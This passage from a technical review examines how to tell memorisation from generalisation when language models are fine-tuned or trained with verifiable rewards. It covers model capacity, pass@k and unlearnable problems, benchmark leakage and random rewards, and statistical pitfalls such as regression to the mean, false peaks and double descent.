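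The choice of reference matters for fine-tuning too. In the invented example, using the model from before the run as the reference gives 5.8 bits of memorisation for the unknown facts and 0.9 for the known ones. These figures include everything the model learned about the task. A reference fine-tuned on similar facts, but not these, would give 4.6 and 0.1 bits if it did as well on these facts as the model did on its held-out facts. *TRAP* recommends this kind of reference for this reason.

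Morris and colleagues also measured how much a model can store. They trained models on random strings, which contain nothing to generalise, so everything the model stores is memorised. As the number of strings grew, the total stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight for GPT-type models. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the method with random labels and small transformers but obtained only about 0.78 bits per weight, which it describes as the most those models stored, not as an upper limit.

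By either figure, the smallest model Kaplan and colleagues used could hold more than a billion bits, far more than their million invented places required. This does not show how much of that capacity was still free after pre-training.

According to Wang and colleagues, Morris and colleagues claim that models start to generalise only once their capacity is full, whereas the artificial-language models generalised from the beginning. But Morris and colleagues compare models trained on datasets of different sizes, while Wang and colleagues follow each model through training. A model with spare capacity could learn the rules in the first few thousand updates and still memorise its entire training set later.

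Capacity may also explain why the three artificial-language models diverged so differently. Recording which 50,000 of the 100,000 combinations were in training takes about 100,000 bits. Judging by their dimensions, the models have very roughly 2,000, 30,000 and 200,000 weights. At 3.6 bits per weight, the smallest could store about 7% of that record, the middle one just about all of it, and the largest several times as much. At 0.78 bits per weight, the middle model could store about a quarter of the record and the largest could still store all of it.

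## Does the split by prior knowledge work for reinforcement learning?

The methods described so far assume that the training set contains an answer or a solution the model could copy. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) shows the model neither of these. The model attempts a problem several times, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. Developers use RLVR mainly for mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers.

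The split by prior knowledge partly works for reinforcement learning. If the model never solves a problem, there is no success to reinforce, so the pass rate before training gives some indication of which problems it can learn from. But the model fails to learn some problems that it occasionally gets right, and some high pass rates come from answers it memorised in pre-training.

### How training rewards an attempt

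The standard algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares the attempts at one problem with each other. Each attempt normally gets a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The algorithm then calculates

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards in the group

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two succeed. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training raises the probability of the tokens in the correct attempts and lowers the probability of those in the wrong ones. If all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

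In RLVR, a model has to produce an answer itself before training can reinforce it, whereas fine-tuning on given answers can make it memorise an answer it would never have produced. A model can still memorise an answer in RLVR, for example if it reaches a correct answer by faulty reasoning and training makes it repeat that reasoning.

### Four groups of problems

The usual way to describe what a model can solve is pass@k, the share of problems that it solves at least once in k attempts. If the model solves one problem with probability p and its attempts are independent, then for that problem

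pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. As k grows, rare successes count for more, and pass@1 and pass@k can move in opposite directions.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 problems. Before training, the model solves 50 of them in half of its attempts and the other 50 in only 2%, so pass@1 is 26% and pass@256 is over 99%. Training raises the pass rate on the first 50 to 90%, but the model stops solving 30 of the hard ones altogether. Pass@1 rises to 45% and pass@256 falls to 70%.

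To see such changes, a researcher can sort the problems into four groups:

- **Solved before and after.** The model could already solve these problems, and training may have made it more reliable.
- **Solved only before.** The model has lost a solution it used to find, much as it loses facts in fine-tuning.
- **Solved only after.** These are the candidates for a new ability.
- **Never solved.**

The groups depend on k, because a few attempts can easily miss a rare success. With eight attempts, the third group will include many problems the model could already solve occasionally.

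### Problems that stay hard despite successes

Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, followed hard problems, those with an initial pass rate below 10%, through training. They called a hard problem unlearnable if the model solved it at least once during training but its pass rate over 32 attempts was still below 10% when validation accuracy had stopped rising.

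They trained each of three models three times on mathematics problems. The table gives shares of the hard problems.

| Model | Learned in all three runs | Unlearnable in all three runs | No success in at least one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 25.6% | 30.2% | 23.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 31.6% | 21.9% | 37.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 14.2% | 16.7% | 47.2% |

The remaining problems had different outcomes in different runs. Of the problems with successes and a consistent outcome, roughly half stayed unlearned.

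The 10% threshold makes some of these labels uncertain. A model that solves a problem 12% of the time has about a 45% chance of scoring below 10% on 32 attempts. Requiring the same result in three runs reduces this chance to about 9%, so bad luck probably doesn't explain most of the unlearnable group.

One possible cause is that successes on these problems are too rare. Chen and colleagues tested this by giving every group exactly one correct and seven wrong attempts, reusing earlier successes where necessary. The model learned the learnable problems more slowly, but the gap between the two kinds of problem remained. Using groups of 64 attempts or fine-tuning on correct solutions from another source did not close the gap either. Loosening the algorithm's limits on each update had no effect.

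Chen and colleagues calculated the gradient that correct attempts at each problem would produce and compared these gradients across problems. The gradients of unlearnable problems had low similarity to those of all other problems, including other unlearnable ones, so learning to solve the rest of the training set helped little with them.

Correct answers to unlearnable problems also often came from bad reasoning. One problem was to find the volume of a region where x, y and z cannot be negative. The model described the region as a square, gave two of its corners a negative coordinate, calculated an area of 256 and multiplied it by an eighth. The result, 32, is correct. When GPT-5-mini graded the reasoning behind correct answers, it gave lower scores on unlearnable problems, and the gap widened during training.

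An occasional correct answer is therefore weak evidence of prior knowledge in mathematics, as it was for the WeaklyKnown facts. A pass rate of 5% can mean that the model sometimes carries out a sound method without errors, or that it sometimes reaches the right number by accident. Only the sound method is useful for training to reinforce. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to read the successful attempts.

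Memorisation can still occur late in the run. When Chen and colleagues continued training, rewards on some unlearnable problems rose sharply while validation performance fell. In another experiment, they trained on the unlearnable problems together with similar problems and subproblems written by GPT-5. Rewards on the original problems improved slightly after 60 steps, but pass@16 on the validation set had been falling since step 20. They interpret the improvement as overfitting. Although the model was never shown a solution, the curves separated much as they did in fine-tuning.

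These experiments used small models and only mathematics. Chen and colleagues suggest that more training on mathematical text before RLVR could help, because it made the gradients of hard problems more similar to those of the other problems. They measured only the gradients in that comparison, so it is unknown whether a model could then learn the hard problems.

### How many successes a run needs

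In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) built a puzzle world where they knew exactly how often the model would succeed before training. A typical puzzle contains a locked chest, a key and a hammer. The key usually works, but sometimes fails by chance, and in a few games the lock has changed and only the hammer works. After two failures with the key, the best choice is to try the hammer.

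They trained small language models from scratch on 9 million written games and controlled how often those games showed a player switching tools in time. They then applied RLVR and checked whether the models learned to switch.

The best predictor was the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt would switch and win. If q_i is the chance that one attempt does so on problem i, and N is the number of attempts per group, this is

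expected successful groups = sum over all groups of [1 − (1 − q_i)^N]

The expected number of successful groups can be calculated from the starting model. A run with about 10 expected successful groups had a one in ten chance of learning to switch, a run with about 35 had an even chance, and a run with about 80 had a nine in ten chance.

Counting groups gives different predictions from counting attempts, because a second success in the same group adds little. Suppose q is 1% on every problem. With 16 attempts per group, getting 35 successful groups takes about 236 groups, or 3,800 attempts. With 256 attempts per group, it takes only 38 groups but 9,700 attempts. In experiments with the same total number of attempts, nine of ten runs with groups of 4 or 16 learned to switch, but only one of ten runs with groups of 256 did.

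Near the threshold, most runs learned to switch either for all nine kinds of obstacle or for none. Of 210 runs, 138 learned it for none, 53 for all nine, and 19 fell in between. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one kind of obstacle during training, yet its probability of switching on that kind rose by 93 percentage points. It had evidently learned a general rule from the other obstacles.

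When successes were too rare, training made the model worse. It kept rewarding the key and cut the model's already small probability of choosing the hammer by between a quarter and a half. More training could reverse this. With the normal amount, the model didn't learn to switch in any of 90 runs at the rarer levels. With four or eight times as much, it learned to switch in 15 of 20 runs at the least rare of these levels, close to the 15.1 predicted by the formula.

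Repetition helped more than the formula predicted. With groups of four attempts and a fixed number of groups, six of ten runs learned to switch when the model saw each problem once, eight when it saw each eight times, and all ten when it saw each 32 times. The formula predicted about six in every case. In a related test, the chance of a winning switch grew sixfold on problems the model had practised eight times and about 2.5-fold on problems it had not seen. Most of the improvement on practised problems may therefore be specific to them, but the gain on new ones shows that the model also learned the rule from repetition.

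The number 35 applies only to this puzzle world and training method. A lower learning rate doubled or tripled it, and the largest model had just 85 million weights. The count also seems to conflict with the results on unlearnable mathematics problems, where more successes didn't help. The difference is probably because every success in the puzzle world uses the same rule, so the updates reinforce each other. Successes that depend on unrelated accidents would not add up.

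### Does this training add new abilities?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RLVR, varying the number of attempts per problem (k). The trained models were better with one attempt, but the originals caught up with tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. This happened with Qwen and Llama models on every mathematics benchmark tested, and also in programming and questions about images. On the Minerva mathematics problems, an original model with 32 billion weights was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. Over one training run, pass@1 rose while pass@256 fell.

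The original model needs only one correct answer in many attempts, so some of its successes could be lucky guesses. To check this, Yue and colleagues read the correct attempts at the hardest GSM8K problems that each model could solve. They found at least one correct line of reasoning for 24 of the 25 problems the original model had solved, and for 23 of 25 for the trained model. Guessing is also unlikely to produce a program that passes all its tests.

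Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR mainly helps a model find solutions it could already produce, and makes some other solutions too rare to find. They contrast this with distillation, where a model learns from a stronger model's solutions and can acquire new methods. Kim, Lee and Yoon (2026) report in *Flat-RLVR* that a modified training algorithm raises pass@256 without lowering single-attempt accuracy, so the loss of rare solutions may be avoidable.

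A 2026 paper by Shan Yang investigates where the gain at one attempt comes from. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 published RLVR models with the models they started from. All the starting models already wrote long reasoning before answering, so a limit on the length of the response could cut them off. Yang divides the gain into three parts:

- **Finishing** is the gain from answering before the limit.
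- **Reliability** is the gain from being right more often when the model finishes.
- **Reach** is the gain on problems that the starting model finished eight times and got wrong every time.

If we ignore reach, accuracy is the share of attempts that finish multiplied by the share of finished attempts that are right. Suppose a model finishes 60% of its attempts before training and gets 80% of those right, for a score of 48%. After training it finishes 90% and gets 82% of those right, for a score of 73.8%. In Yang's formula, finishing accounts for 0.3 × 0.82, or 24.6 points, of the 25.8-point gain, and reliability accounts for 0.6 × 0.02, or 1.2 points.

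Without a correction, reach would look too large, because the problems that the starting model failed eight times include some on which it was merely unlucky. Yang therefore subtracts the starting model's score on problems that the trained model failed eight times. Across 18 pairs of models and 300 physics problems, there were 128 cases in which the trained model succeeded but the starting model finished and failed all eight attempts, and 153 cases of the reverse, so the correction matters a great deal.

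After the subtraction, reach was at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. At tight length limits, finishing accounted for 82% of the change. When the starting model had enough room to finish, the gain was mainly in reliability.

Yang also checked 144 physics results in which only the trained model had succeeded. For 121 of them, Yang gave the starting model 56 more attempts, and it solved 87. Another 22 apparent gains disappeared when Yang generated new answers, 9 were differences in the form of the answer, and 3 still looked like real gains. Yang read the other 23 cases without running the extra attempts and found two more, for a total of five out of 144.

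Some of the study's choices lower the reach it measures. It doesn't count a problem that the starting model never solved towards reach if the model left even one attempt unfinished. These problems accounted for a tenth to a third of the gain, and including them would raise reach to 6.7 points for ProRL v2, a model trained for unusually long. The main physics set also contained only problems that another model could sometimes solve, although reach was still at most 1.8 points on an unfiltered set.

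### A case where the gain remained at large k

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found a very different result in *AUXSPEC*. They trained a Qwen model with 27 billion weights to turn descriptions of programming problems into formal specifications in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. They fine-tuned it on examples, then used reinforcement learning on other problems. During reinforcement learning, its single-attempt accuracy on 300 test problems rose from 18.7% to 65.7%.

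With 256 attempts per problem (k = 256), the model solved 85.7% of the problems before reinforcement learning and 96.3% after it. The trained model solved 88.2% with only eight attempts. The four groups were as follows.

| | Solved after | Not solved after |
|---|---|---|
| **Solved before** | 256 | 1 |
| **Not solved before** | 33 | 10 |

A result of 33 against 1 is far too uneven to be sampling chance. The starting model would have solved some of the 33 with more attempts, since its score was still rising by 2.7 points at the last doubling of k. But in Yue and colleagues' pattern the curves cross, and here they were still more than 10 points apart.

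The reward was also different because a failed attempt could still receive partial credit, for instance if the specification compiled but failed a test. No attempt passed in 37% of the groups for this task, but partial credit differed between attempts in 87.9% of those groups, so the model could still learn from them. A problem the model never solves is therefore useless for training only if the reward is all or nothing.

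The comparison uses the fine-tuned model as its baseline, but fine-tuning had damaged other abilities. Accuracy on the AIME 2025 mathematics contest fell from 84.1% to 31.0% in fine-tuning and recovered to 69.3% after reinforcement learning, which did not train on contest mathematics. Reinforcement learning may likewise have restored abilities needed to solve some of the 33 problems. But recovery is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because the original Qwen model solved only 14.3% of the test problems in four attempts.

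The studies can all be right about their own cases. Yang's starting models already got 85% to 91% of their finished MATH-500 answers right, which left little to discover, while the Lean task was new enough that the starting model usually failed. Other researchers have reported that prolonged reinforcement learning adds most where the starting model is weak, which fits this explanation. But task difficulty and partial credit changed together here, so we cannot tell how much each contributed.

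Part of the dispute is about what counts as a "new" ability. Every sequence of tokens has some probability, and Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would eventually form a correct solution. It is more useful to ask whether the starting model solves the problem in a realistic number of attempts. In the puzzle world, an action too rare to appear in practice became the model's usual choice, which is a new ability for someone using the model.

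### When the model already knows the benchmark

All these comparisons treat the original model's correct answers as evidence that it can solve the problems. But it may have memorised the answers, because popular benchmarks are on the internet and can leak into pre-training data.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving models only the beginning of a problem. One problem asks for how many positive integers n > 1 the number 2^24 is a perfect nth power. Given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the question exactly and correctly answered 7, though nothing in those words implies the rest of the question.

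The table shows what happened when the models saw the first 60% of each problem.

| Benchmark | Model | Rest of the problem reproduced exactly | Correct answer given |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6% | 53.6% |
| MATH-500 | Llama 3.1 8B | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0% | 1.0% |

The newer benchmark works as a control, like the passages outside the training data in Cooper and colleagues' study. AIME, an annual contest, gives a closer comparison because its format is the same each year. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 20% of the 2024 problems exactly and none of the 2025 ones, although there were only 30 of each.

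These leaks also affect Yue and colleagues' evidence, since they used Qwen models with MATH-500 and AIME 2024. If the original model can recall an answer, it will probably produce it at least once in many attempts, which leaves the trained model less chance to show a new ability. But leakage probably doesn't explain the loss of solutions on Minerva, where Wu and colleagues found almost no exact completions (0.37%).

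### Gains from random and wrong rewards

Memorised benchmarks may help explain why even random rewards can raise a model's accuracy. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) recounts that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo 2 models gained little or got worse, and Qwen's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025.

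Wu and colleagues reproduced the contrast between Qwen and Llama using random rewards, with a 50% chance of 1, and rewards for matching a wrong answer that the model often gave. Part of Qwen's apparent gain came from the prompt. Qwen did much worse with a chat template than without one, and much of the improvement in training only brought it back to its score without the template. A researcher who measured prior knowledge with the template would have classed problems that Qwen could already solve without it as unknown.

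To remove leakage, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic expressions of 5, 10 or more steps from random numbers and operations. Only correct rewards improved the model steadily, and they took it beyond its original limit. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain, while rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged the model's mathematical ability. They conclude that leaked answers, rather than Qwen's strength in mathematics, explain the gains on MATH-500.

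That conclusion is too strong for this experiment, because long calculations differ from MATH-500 problems in more than leakage. A model might improve on word problems by switching to a better style of reasoning, which would help less with arithmetic. *Checking the Checkers* describes two rival explanations. In one, a limit on update size happens to strengthen the model's existing tendency to reason in the style of program code. In the other, stronger models tolerate random rewards better, and there are reports of gains in models outside the Qwen family.

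*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also questions the leakage explanation, noting that the only leaked problems researchers had found in Qwen-Math came from evaluation sets such as MATH-500. It argues that updates under random rewards mainly change how concentrated the model's output probabilities are. Concentrating them could help a model whose most probable answer is already correct. This would explain how a model could gain from a reward that carries no useful information, but the gain could come from either a reasoning skill or a memorised answer.

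*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looked for recall more directly. Training with incorrect rewards improved Qwen3-8B across six benchmarks but did not raise the low scores of Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. It also made Qwen2.5-Math-7B better at completing truncated problems, which a general improvement in reasoning would not easily explain. This effect was weaker in Qwen3-8B, so there is less evidence of memorisation in that model.

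*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, one from an earlier and one from a later stage of its original training, on the same stored responses with the same random rewards, and got different results. The number of correct responses that happened to be rewarded was the same for both, so the difference must come from what each checkpoint had already learned. The comparison does not show whether that was a skill or a set of answers.

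Developers can use the truncated-problem test alongside the pass rate. If the model gives the right answer when 40% of the question is missing, that problem should go in a separate group, whatever its pass rate. The test will miss answers that the model recalls only from the full question, so developers should also track accuracy on problems written after the model's pre-training. A second run with random rewards gives a baseline. If the score rises almost as much in that run, most of the gain did not depend on rewarding correct answers.

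## When do these curves mislead?

Training with random rewards can raise a score even though the rewards carry no information about the answers. Curves for known and unknown examples can also move for reasons unrelated to memorising or forgetting, sometimes without any training.

### Regression to the mean

Suppose a model answers each of 1,000 questions correctly half the time, and a researcher sorts the questions into known and unknown groups by grading one attempt at each. About 500 questions go into the known group, which starts at 100% accuracy, and the rest go into the unknown group, which starts at 0%. When the researcher asks all the questions again, both groups score about 50%. A plot of these scores seems to show forgetting in the known group and learning in the unknown group, although the model wasn't trained between the two rounds.

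More attempts per question reduce the effect. If true pass rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the questions a model gets right in all of n attempts have an average pass rate of (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). That is 67% for one attempt and 92% for ten. Real pass rates cluster near 0 and 1, so the fall from 100% is usually smaller.

Assuming that a model starts with perfect accuracy on well-known facts can substantially overstate how much accuracy it loses during fine-tuning. Kaplan and colleagues counted a fact as HighlyKnown only if the model answered correctly in all 20 grading runs. In the smallest model, accuracy on held-out HighlyKnown facts ended at about 80%, which they describe as 13 points below the level before fine-tuning. The starting level was therefore about 93%, and assuming 100% would overstate the loss by about half.

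The control is to measure both groups again before training, with fresh samples, and to start the curves from that second measurement.

Retesting the same model does not remove every effect of selection, however. In *The Frontier Must Grow*, Schröder (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to predict what short computer programs print. The exam was 889 programs whose output the model had failed to predict in four attempts. The original model got only 12 right on a retest, so luck in sampling was a small problem. After one round of training, four versions of the model got between 92 and 131 right, an average gain of about 12 percentage points. But on a new exam of 2,340 programs, chosen without regard to the model's answers, average accuracy rose only from 8.3% to 8.7%.

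Retraining changes which programs a model happens to get right. On an exam made up of programs the model used to fail, every new success raises the score, and there are almost no old successes to lose. Schröder attributes most of the first gain to this selection, though it may not explain the whole difference, because the new exam also covered more kinds of program. The next two rounds did raise accuracy on the new exam, to 13.8% and 16.7%.

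Choosing test questions without using the model's earlier answers avoids this problem. If the researcher needs groups selected by those answers, a control run tested on the same groups will show how far their scores would drift anyway, as Kaplan and colleagues' run without unknown facts did.

Selecting questions after training can create the same pattern. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) compared Llama 3 8B with its successor, Llama 3.1 8B, on 2,000 exam questions, with ten attempts at each. Average accuracy rose by 1.6 points. Among the questions that the older model got right at most 20% of the time, 163 improved by more than Cacioli's threshold for noise and none got worse. Among those it got right at least 80% of the time, 105 got worse and none improved. Cacioli attributes this partly to regression to the mean, but the analysis also left out every question that both models always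 got wrong or always got right, so any remaining question that the older model had always missed was bound to improve.

### Single questions that flip

A network can start getting some questions wrong that it used to get right, even if its average accuracy never falls. *Forget Me Not* (2025) defines the forget fraction as the share of test examples that a network gets right at some epoch but wrong at the end of training.

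Some of these flips are noise. When Schröder retrained models on the same data with a different random seed, average accuracy on the new exam hardly changed, but each retrained model differed from its original on 90 to 144 of the 2,340 programs. A list of the facts that one run "forgot" would contain many that another run kept.

Greedy decoding makes the problem worse because it gives only one answer per question. In Cacioli's comparison of the Llama models, 329 questions flipped between right and wrong under greedy decoding, and 83 of these showed no reliable change over ten samples. Greedy decoding also missed 179 of the 425 changes that Cacioli counted as reliable. Some of the 425 may themselves be chance, since the threshold was a difference of two answers in ten. A question that both models answer correctly half the time would reach that threshold in about half of all comparisons.

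Questions about material left out of training show how much change to expect anyway. In *FictionalQA*, the questions that went from wrong to right looked much the same whether or not their events were in the training data.

### Ceilings and floors

A group that starts near 100% has almost no room to rise, and one that starts near 0% has almost no room to fall. These limits alone create part of the contrast between the known and unknown curves.

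Ceilings also distort comparisons of learning speed. The odds of a correct answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Suppose training multiplies the odds by 2.7 on every question. A group of questions that starts at 50% accuracy rises to 73%, while a group that starts at 95% rises to 98%. The first group gains 23 points and the second gains 3, although training had the same effect on the odds in both.

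A ceiling can also hide damage. Greedy decoding gives the right answer whether its probability is 99% or 55%, so a known fact can lose most of its lead over the competing answers before accuracy falls. Plotting the log-probability of the correct answer alongside accuracy would show this earlier. Reporting how many questions could change from wrong to right, and how many from right to wrong, also helps. In Cacioli's data, Llama 3 got 906 of the 2,000 questions wrong in all ten attempts and 524 right in all ten.

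### A change of format

Gekhman and colleagues graded what the model already knew using prompts with four solved examples, then trained and tested it with only an instruction to answer the question. Their comparisons between training sets are still fair because every set used the same formats, but a change of format makes the beginning of a single curve hard to interpret.

Suppose that before training, a model gets 100% of the known questions right with solved examples but only 40% with the plain instruction. After training, it gets 90% right with the plain instruction. That is a gain of 50 points over the plain-instruction baseline but a loss of 10 from the solved-examples baseline. Most of the gain probably comes from learning the format, while the loss could be due to forgetting or to not having fully learned the format.

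A result from Kaplan and colleagues suggests that such mismatches occur in practice. Before fine-tuning, the smallest model got some WeaklyKnown questions right, although greedy decoding had never produced a correct answer to them during grading. A difference in the prompt, decoding method or answer matching could explain this, and so could regression to the mean.

A researcher can separate the effects of format and knowledge by testing the starting model in the new format and every checkpoint with the original grading prompts. If accuracy falls in the new format but not with the old prompts, the model still has the facts. If it falls with both, the format alone doesn't explain the drop, although the model may still hold some knowledge that neither prompt brings out.

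### Answers the model can guess

A model can get better at guessing without learning any of the facts. Suppose it knows nothing about 100 people, 50 actors and 50 politicians, and answers "actor" whenever it is asked for their occupation. Grading its answers puts the actors in the known group and the politicians in the unknown group. If training changes its default answer to "politician", accuracy falls from 100% to 0% on the known group and rises from 0% to 100% on the unknown group. The model then appears to have forgotten every known fact and learned every unknown one, although only its default answer has changed.

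Grading with many samples makes this extreme case unlikely, because the model will usually produce several common guesses. Milder versions can still occur when a few answers are very common.

Yes-or-no questions are the easiest to guess. In *FineTuneBench*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) used OpenAI's and Google's fine-tuning services to teach five models facts about invented people, such as their weight. They then asked the models questions that depended on those facts, such as whether someone weighed more than 150 pounds. The models got 38% to 63% of these right before training, when they could not have known anything about the people, and 45% to 61% after it. Without the earlier scores, the later ones could be mistaken for partial generalisation.

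The simplest baseline is the score a model would get by always giving the most common training answer to each kind of question. Testing on held-out unknown examples shows whether the model has learned to guess better than that. A stronger control is a second training run with the answers shuffled among questions of the same kind. Shuffling preserves how often each answer appears but breaks the link between each name and its fact, so any improvement on held-out questions must come from better guessing or learning the answer format.

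The mix of subjects also matters. In Kaplan and colleagues' development data, 36% of the questions about capitals were Unknown, compared with 8% to 11% of those that ask for a country or a language. The curve for an unknown group with a larger share of questions about capitals could rise more slowly simply because capitals are harder to guess.

### Rare facts

Models know common facts better than rare ones, so unknown examples tend to involve less familiar names. If the model fits these examples slowly, it may be partly because the names are rare.

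For example, suppose common facts take 3 epochs to fit and rare ones take 12, whether or not the model already knew them. If 80% of the known facts and 20% of the unknown ones are common, the known facts take 4.8 epochs on average and the unknown ones 10.2. Prior knowledge then seems to make learning about twice as fast, but the whole difference comes from how common the facts are.

Rarity could also explain some of the harm from unknown examples. Gekhman and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Gaurav Ghosal and colleagues in which models fine-tuned on well-known facts were more accurate than models fine-tuned on unpopular ones. They suggest that this is because the models were less familiar with the unpopular facts. Since models tend to know popular facts better, the comparison cannot show whether popularity or prior knowledge matters.

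One control is to compare known and unknown facts of similar popularity and answer length. Another is to use two models with different prior knowledge, so that the same question is a known example for one and an unknown example for the other. The cleanest solution is to invent facts and choose at random which ones the model learns beforehand. Dang and colleagues came close to this by choosing which invented people their model would learn about before fine-tuning.

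### False peaks

Even a model whose true accuracy never changes will have a best checkpoint. With 1,000 development questions and a true accuracy of 43%, the standard error of each measurement is

√(0.43 × 0.57 ÷ 1,000) = 0.016, or about 1.6 percentage points

If a researcher measures 50 checkpoints with independent errors of this size, the best one will score about 46.5% on average. The curve then seems to fall by 3.5 points from its peak, even though the true score has not changed. In practice the errors are correlated, because neighbouring checkpoints are similar and answer the same questions. With a correlation of 0.8, the best score will be about 1.6 points too high.

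A second held-out set solves this problem. The researcher chooses the checkpoint on the development set, then reports its accuracy on questions not used to choose it. Gekhman and colleagues did this with more than 10,000 test questions, which gives a standard error of about half a percentage point. An error that small can hardly explain the fall they measured.

*FineTuneBench* reports the highest score from several training lengths. For its news facts, it compared four lengths using 50 questions. At 66% accuracy, the standard error is 6.7 points, so choosing the higher-scoring of two equally good checkpoints would raise the reported score by almost 4 points on average if their errors were independent.

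The standard error formula also assumes that the questions are independent. Suppose 1,000 questions come from 25 templates with 40 questions each, and results within a template have a correlation of 0.1. The variance is then 1 + 39 × 0.1 = 4.9 times as large, and the standard error rises from 1.6 to 3.5 points. Schröder's original exam used 25 templates. The third round of training seemed to help all four versions of the model when the statistical test treated every program as independent, but the gain was clear in only one or two when the analysis accounted for the templates.

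When comparing two checkpoints on the same questions, it is better to count the questions whose results changed. If, out of 1,000 questions, the later checkpoint gets 60 wrong that the earlier one got right, and 40 right that the earlier one got wrong, accuracy has fallen by 2 points. The standard error of that difference is roughly √(60 + 40) ÷ 1,000, or 1 point. Treating the two scores as independent would give about 2.2 points.

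None of these calculations covers the randomness of training itself. To check that, a researcher has to repeat the run with different seeds and see whether the peak appears at a similar point. Plotting the runs separately helps, because averaging curves that peak at different times produces a lower, flatter peak than the individual runs have.

### Peaks that depend on the schedule or the measure

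Most training runs lower the learning rate over time, which can move or hide a peak. Suppose the rate falls linearly to zero over ten epochs. The updates then add up to roughly the same total size as five epochs at the initial rate. If the curve would start to decline after six epochs at a constant initial rate, the decline may never appear in this run. The curve would end flat because of the schedule, and could still decline in a longer run.

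When the learning rate changes during training, the fifth epoch of a 50-epoch run is not equivalent to the end of a five-epoch run. Gekhman and colleagues used a constant rate, which makes their epochs easier to compare. With a changing rate, the researcher should plot the rate below the curve and repeat the run with another schedule to see if the peak moves.

Howard and Whitaker (2023), in *Can LLMs learn from a single example?*, show that the learning-rate schedule can strongly shape a loss curve. They fine-tuned a model on science questions, raising and lowering the learning rate once in each of two epochs. In the second epoch, the training loss fell sharply on questions the model had first seen at a high rate, then rose on those it had first seen at a low rate. The validation loss got worse and then recovered. When they used a single cycle over three epochs, the validation loss did not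 jump until the third epoch, but they had also changed a LoRA setting, which slowed learning.

In that longer run, validation accuracy kept improving while the loss got worse. This can happen because loss also depends on the model's confidence. Suppose a model gets 60% of its questions right, giving the correct answer a probability of 0.7 on those and 0.3 on the rest. Its average loss is 0.70. Later it gets 65% right, but the probabilities are now 0.95 and 0.02. Accuracy has risen by 5 percentage points, while the loss has doubled to 1.40.

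The earlier checkpoint has lower loss, but the later one has higher accuracy. Ruan and colleagues' over-memorised models showed a similar split. A researcher should plot both measures and decide before the run which one to use for choosing the checkpoint. If users will rely on the model's confidence, the rise in loss matters even when accuracy doesn't fall.

### Improvement after memorisation

Readers can see a decline that is not real or misread the cause of a decline. A real decline or plateau can also be temporary.

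In *FineTuneBench*, the OpenAI models could repeat nearly all their training answers after 10 to 20 epochs, but accuracy on reworded questions kept improving up to 30 epochs. Stopping when training accuracy levelled off would have missed that improvement. But some of the learning was too broad. A model that had learned the temperature at the start of a baseball game in September 2024 gave the same temperature when asked about a future date.

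**Grokking** is a longer delay of this kind between fitting the training set and generalising. Liu and Lu's networks showed it on modular addition. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, credit Alethea Power and colleagues with discovering it in a two-layer transformer trained on a small algorithmic dataset. Later work suggests that the network gradually strengthens a general solution while training accuracy is already perfect. This requires a rule that the network can find. A list of unrelated birthplaces contains no such rule, so longer training on it can't teach the network other people's birthplaces in this way.

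In **epoch-wise double descent**, test error falls, rises and falls again, so accuracy peaks twice. According to *Instance-dependent Early Stopping* (2025), this typically occurs when a small share of the labels are wrong, and the second peak is higher than the first. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) says it can happen when about 5% of the labels are wrong, and warns that early stopping with low patience will miss the second peak. Patience is the number of checks without improvement that a developer allows before ending the run.

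*Forget Me Not* links the dip in accuracy to the memorisation of wrong labels. Late in training, most of the examples the network is still memorising have correct labels, and the paper attributes the second rise to general but difficult patterns in those examples. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) finds that both the dip and the second rise disappear when the researchers remove the wrong labels. But its measurements suggest that wrong labels dominate the updates to the network's output stage during the second rise, which is hard to reconcile with an explanation based on correct labels alone. The cause of the second rise is therefore less certain than the role of label noise. These studies also do not settle what happens with real annotation errors, which a model may fit from the start.

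### Grokking in pre-training

Li and colleagues looked for grokking in the pre-training of OLMoE, an open language model with 7 billion weights. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token passes through only some of its sub-networks, called experts. They took ten evenly spaced checkpoints and lightly fine-tuned each one to follow instructions before testing it. They used 10,000 training samples and 10,000 test samples in each of four areas: mathematics, code, common sense and specialist knowledge.

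A training sample was counted as memorised once its loss stayed low and close to its final value. Benchmark accuracy began to rise steadily only after many samples had been memorised. The delay was longer for mathematics and code than for the other two areas, and there was no single moment of grokking for the whole model.

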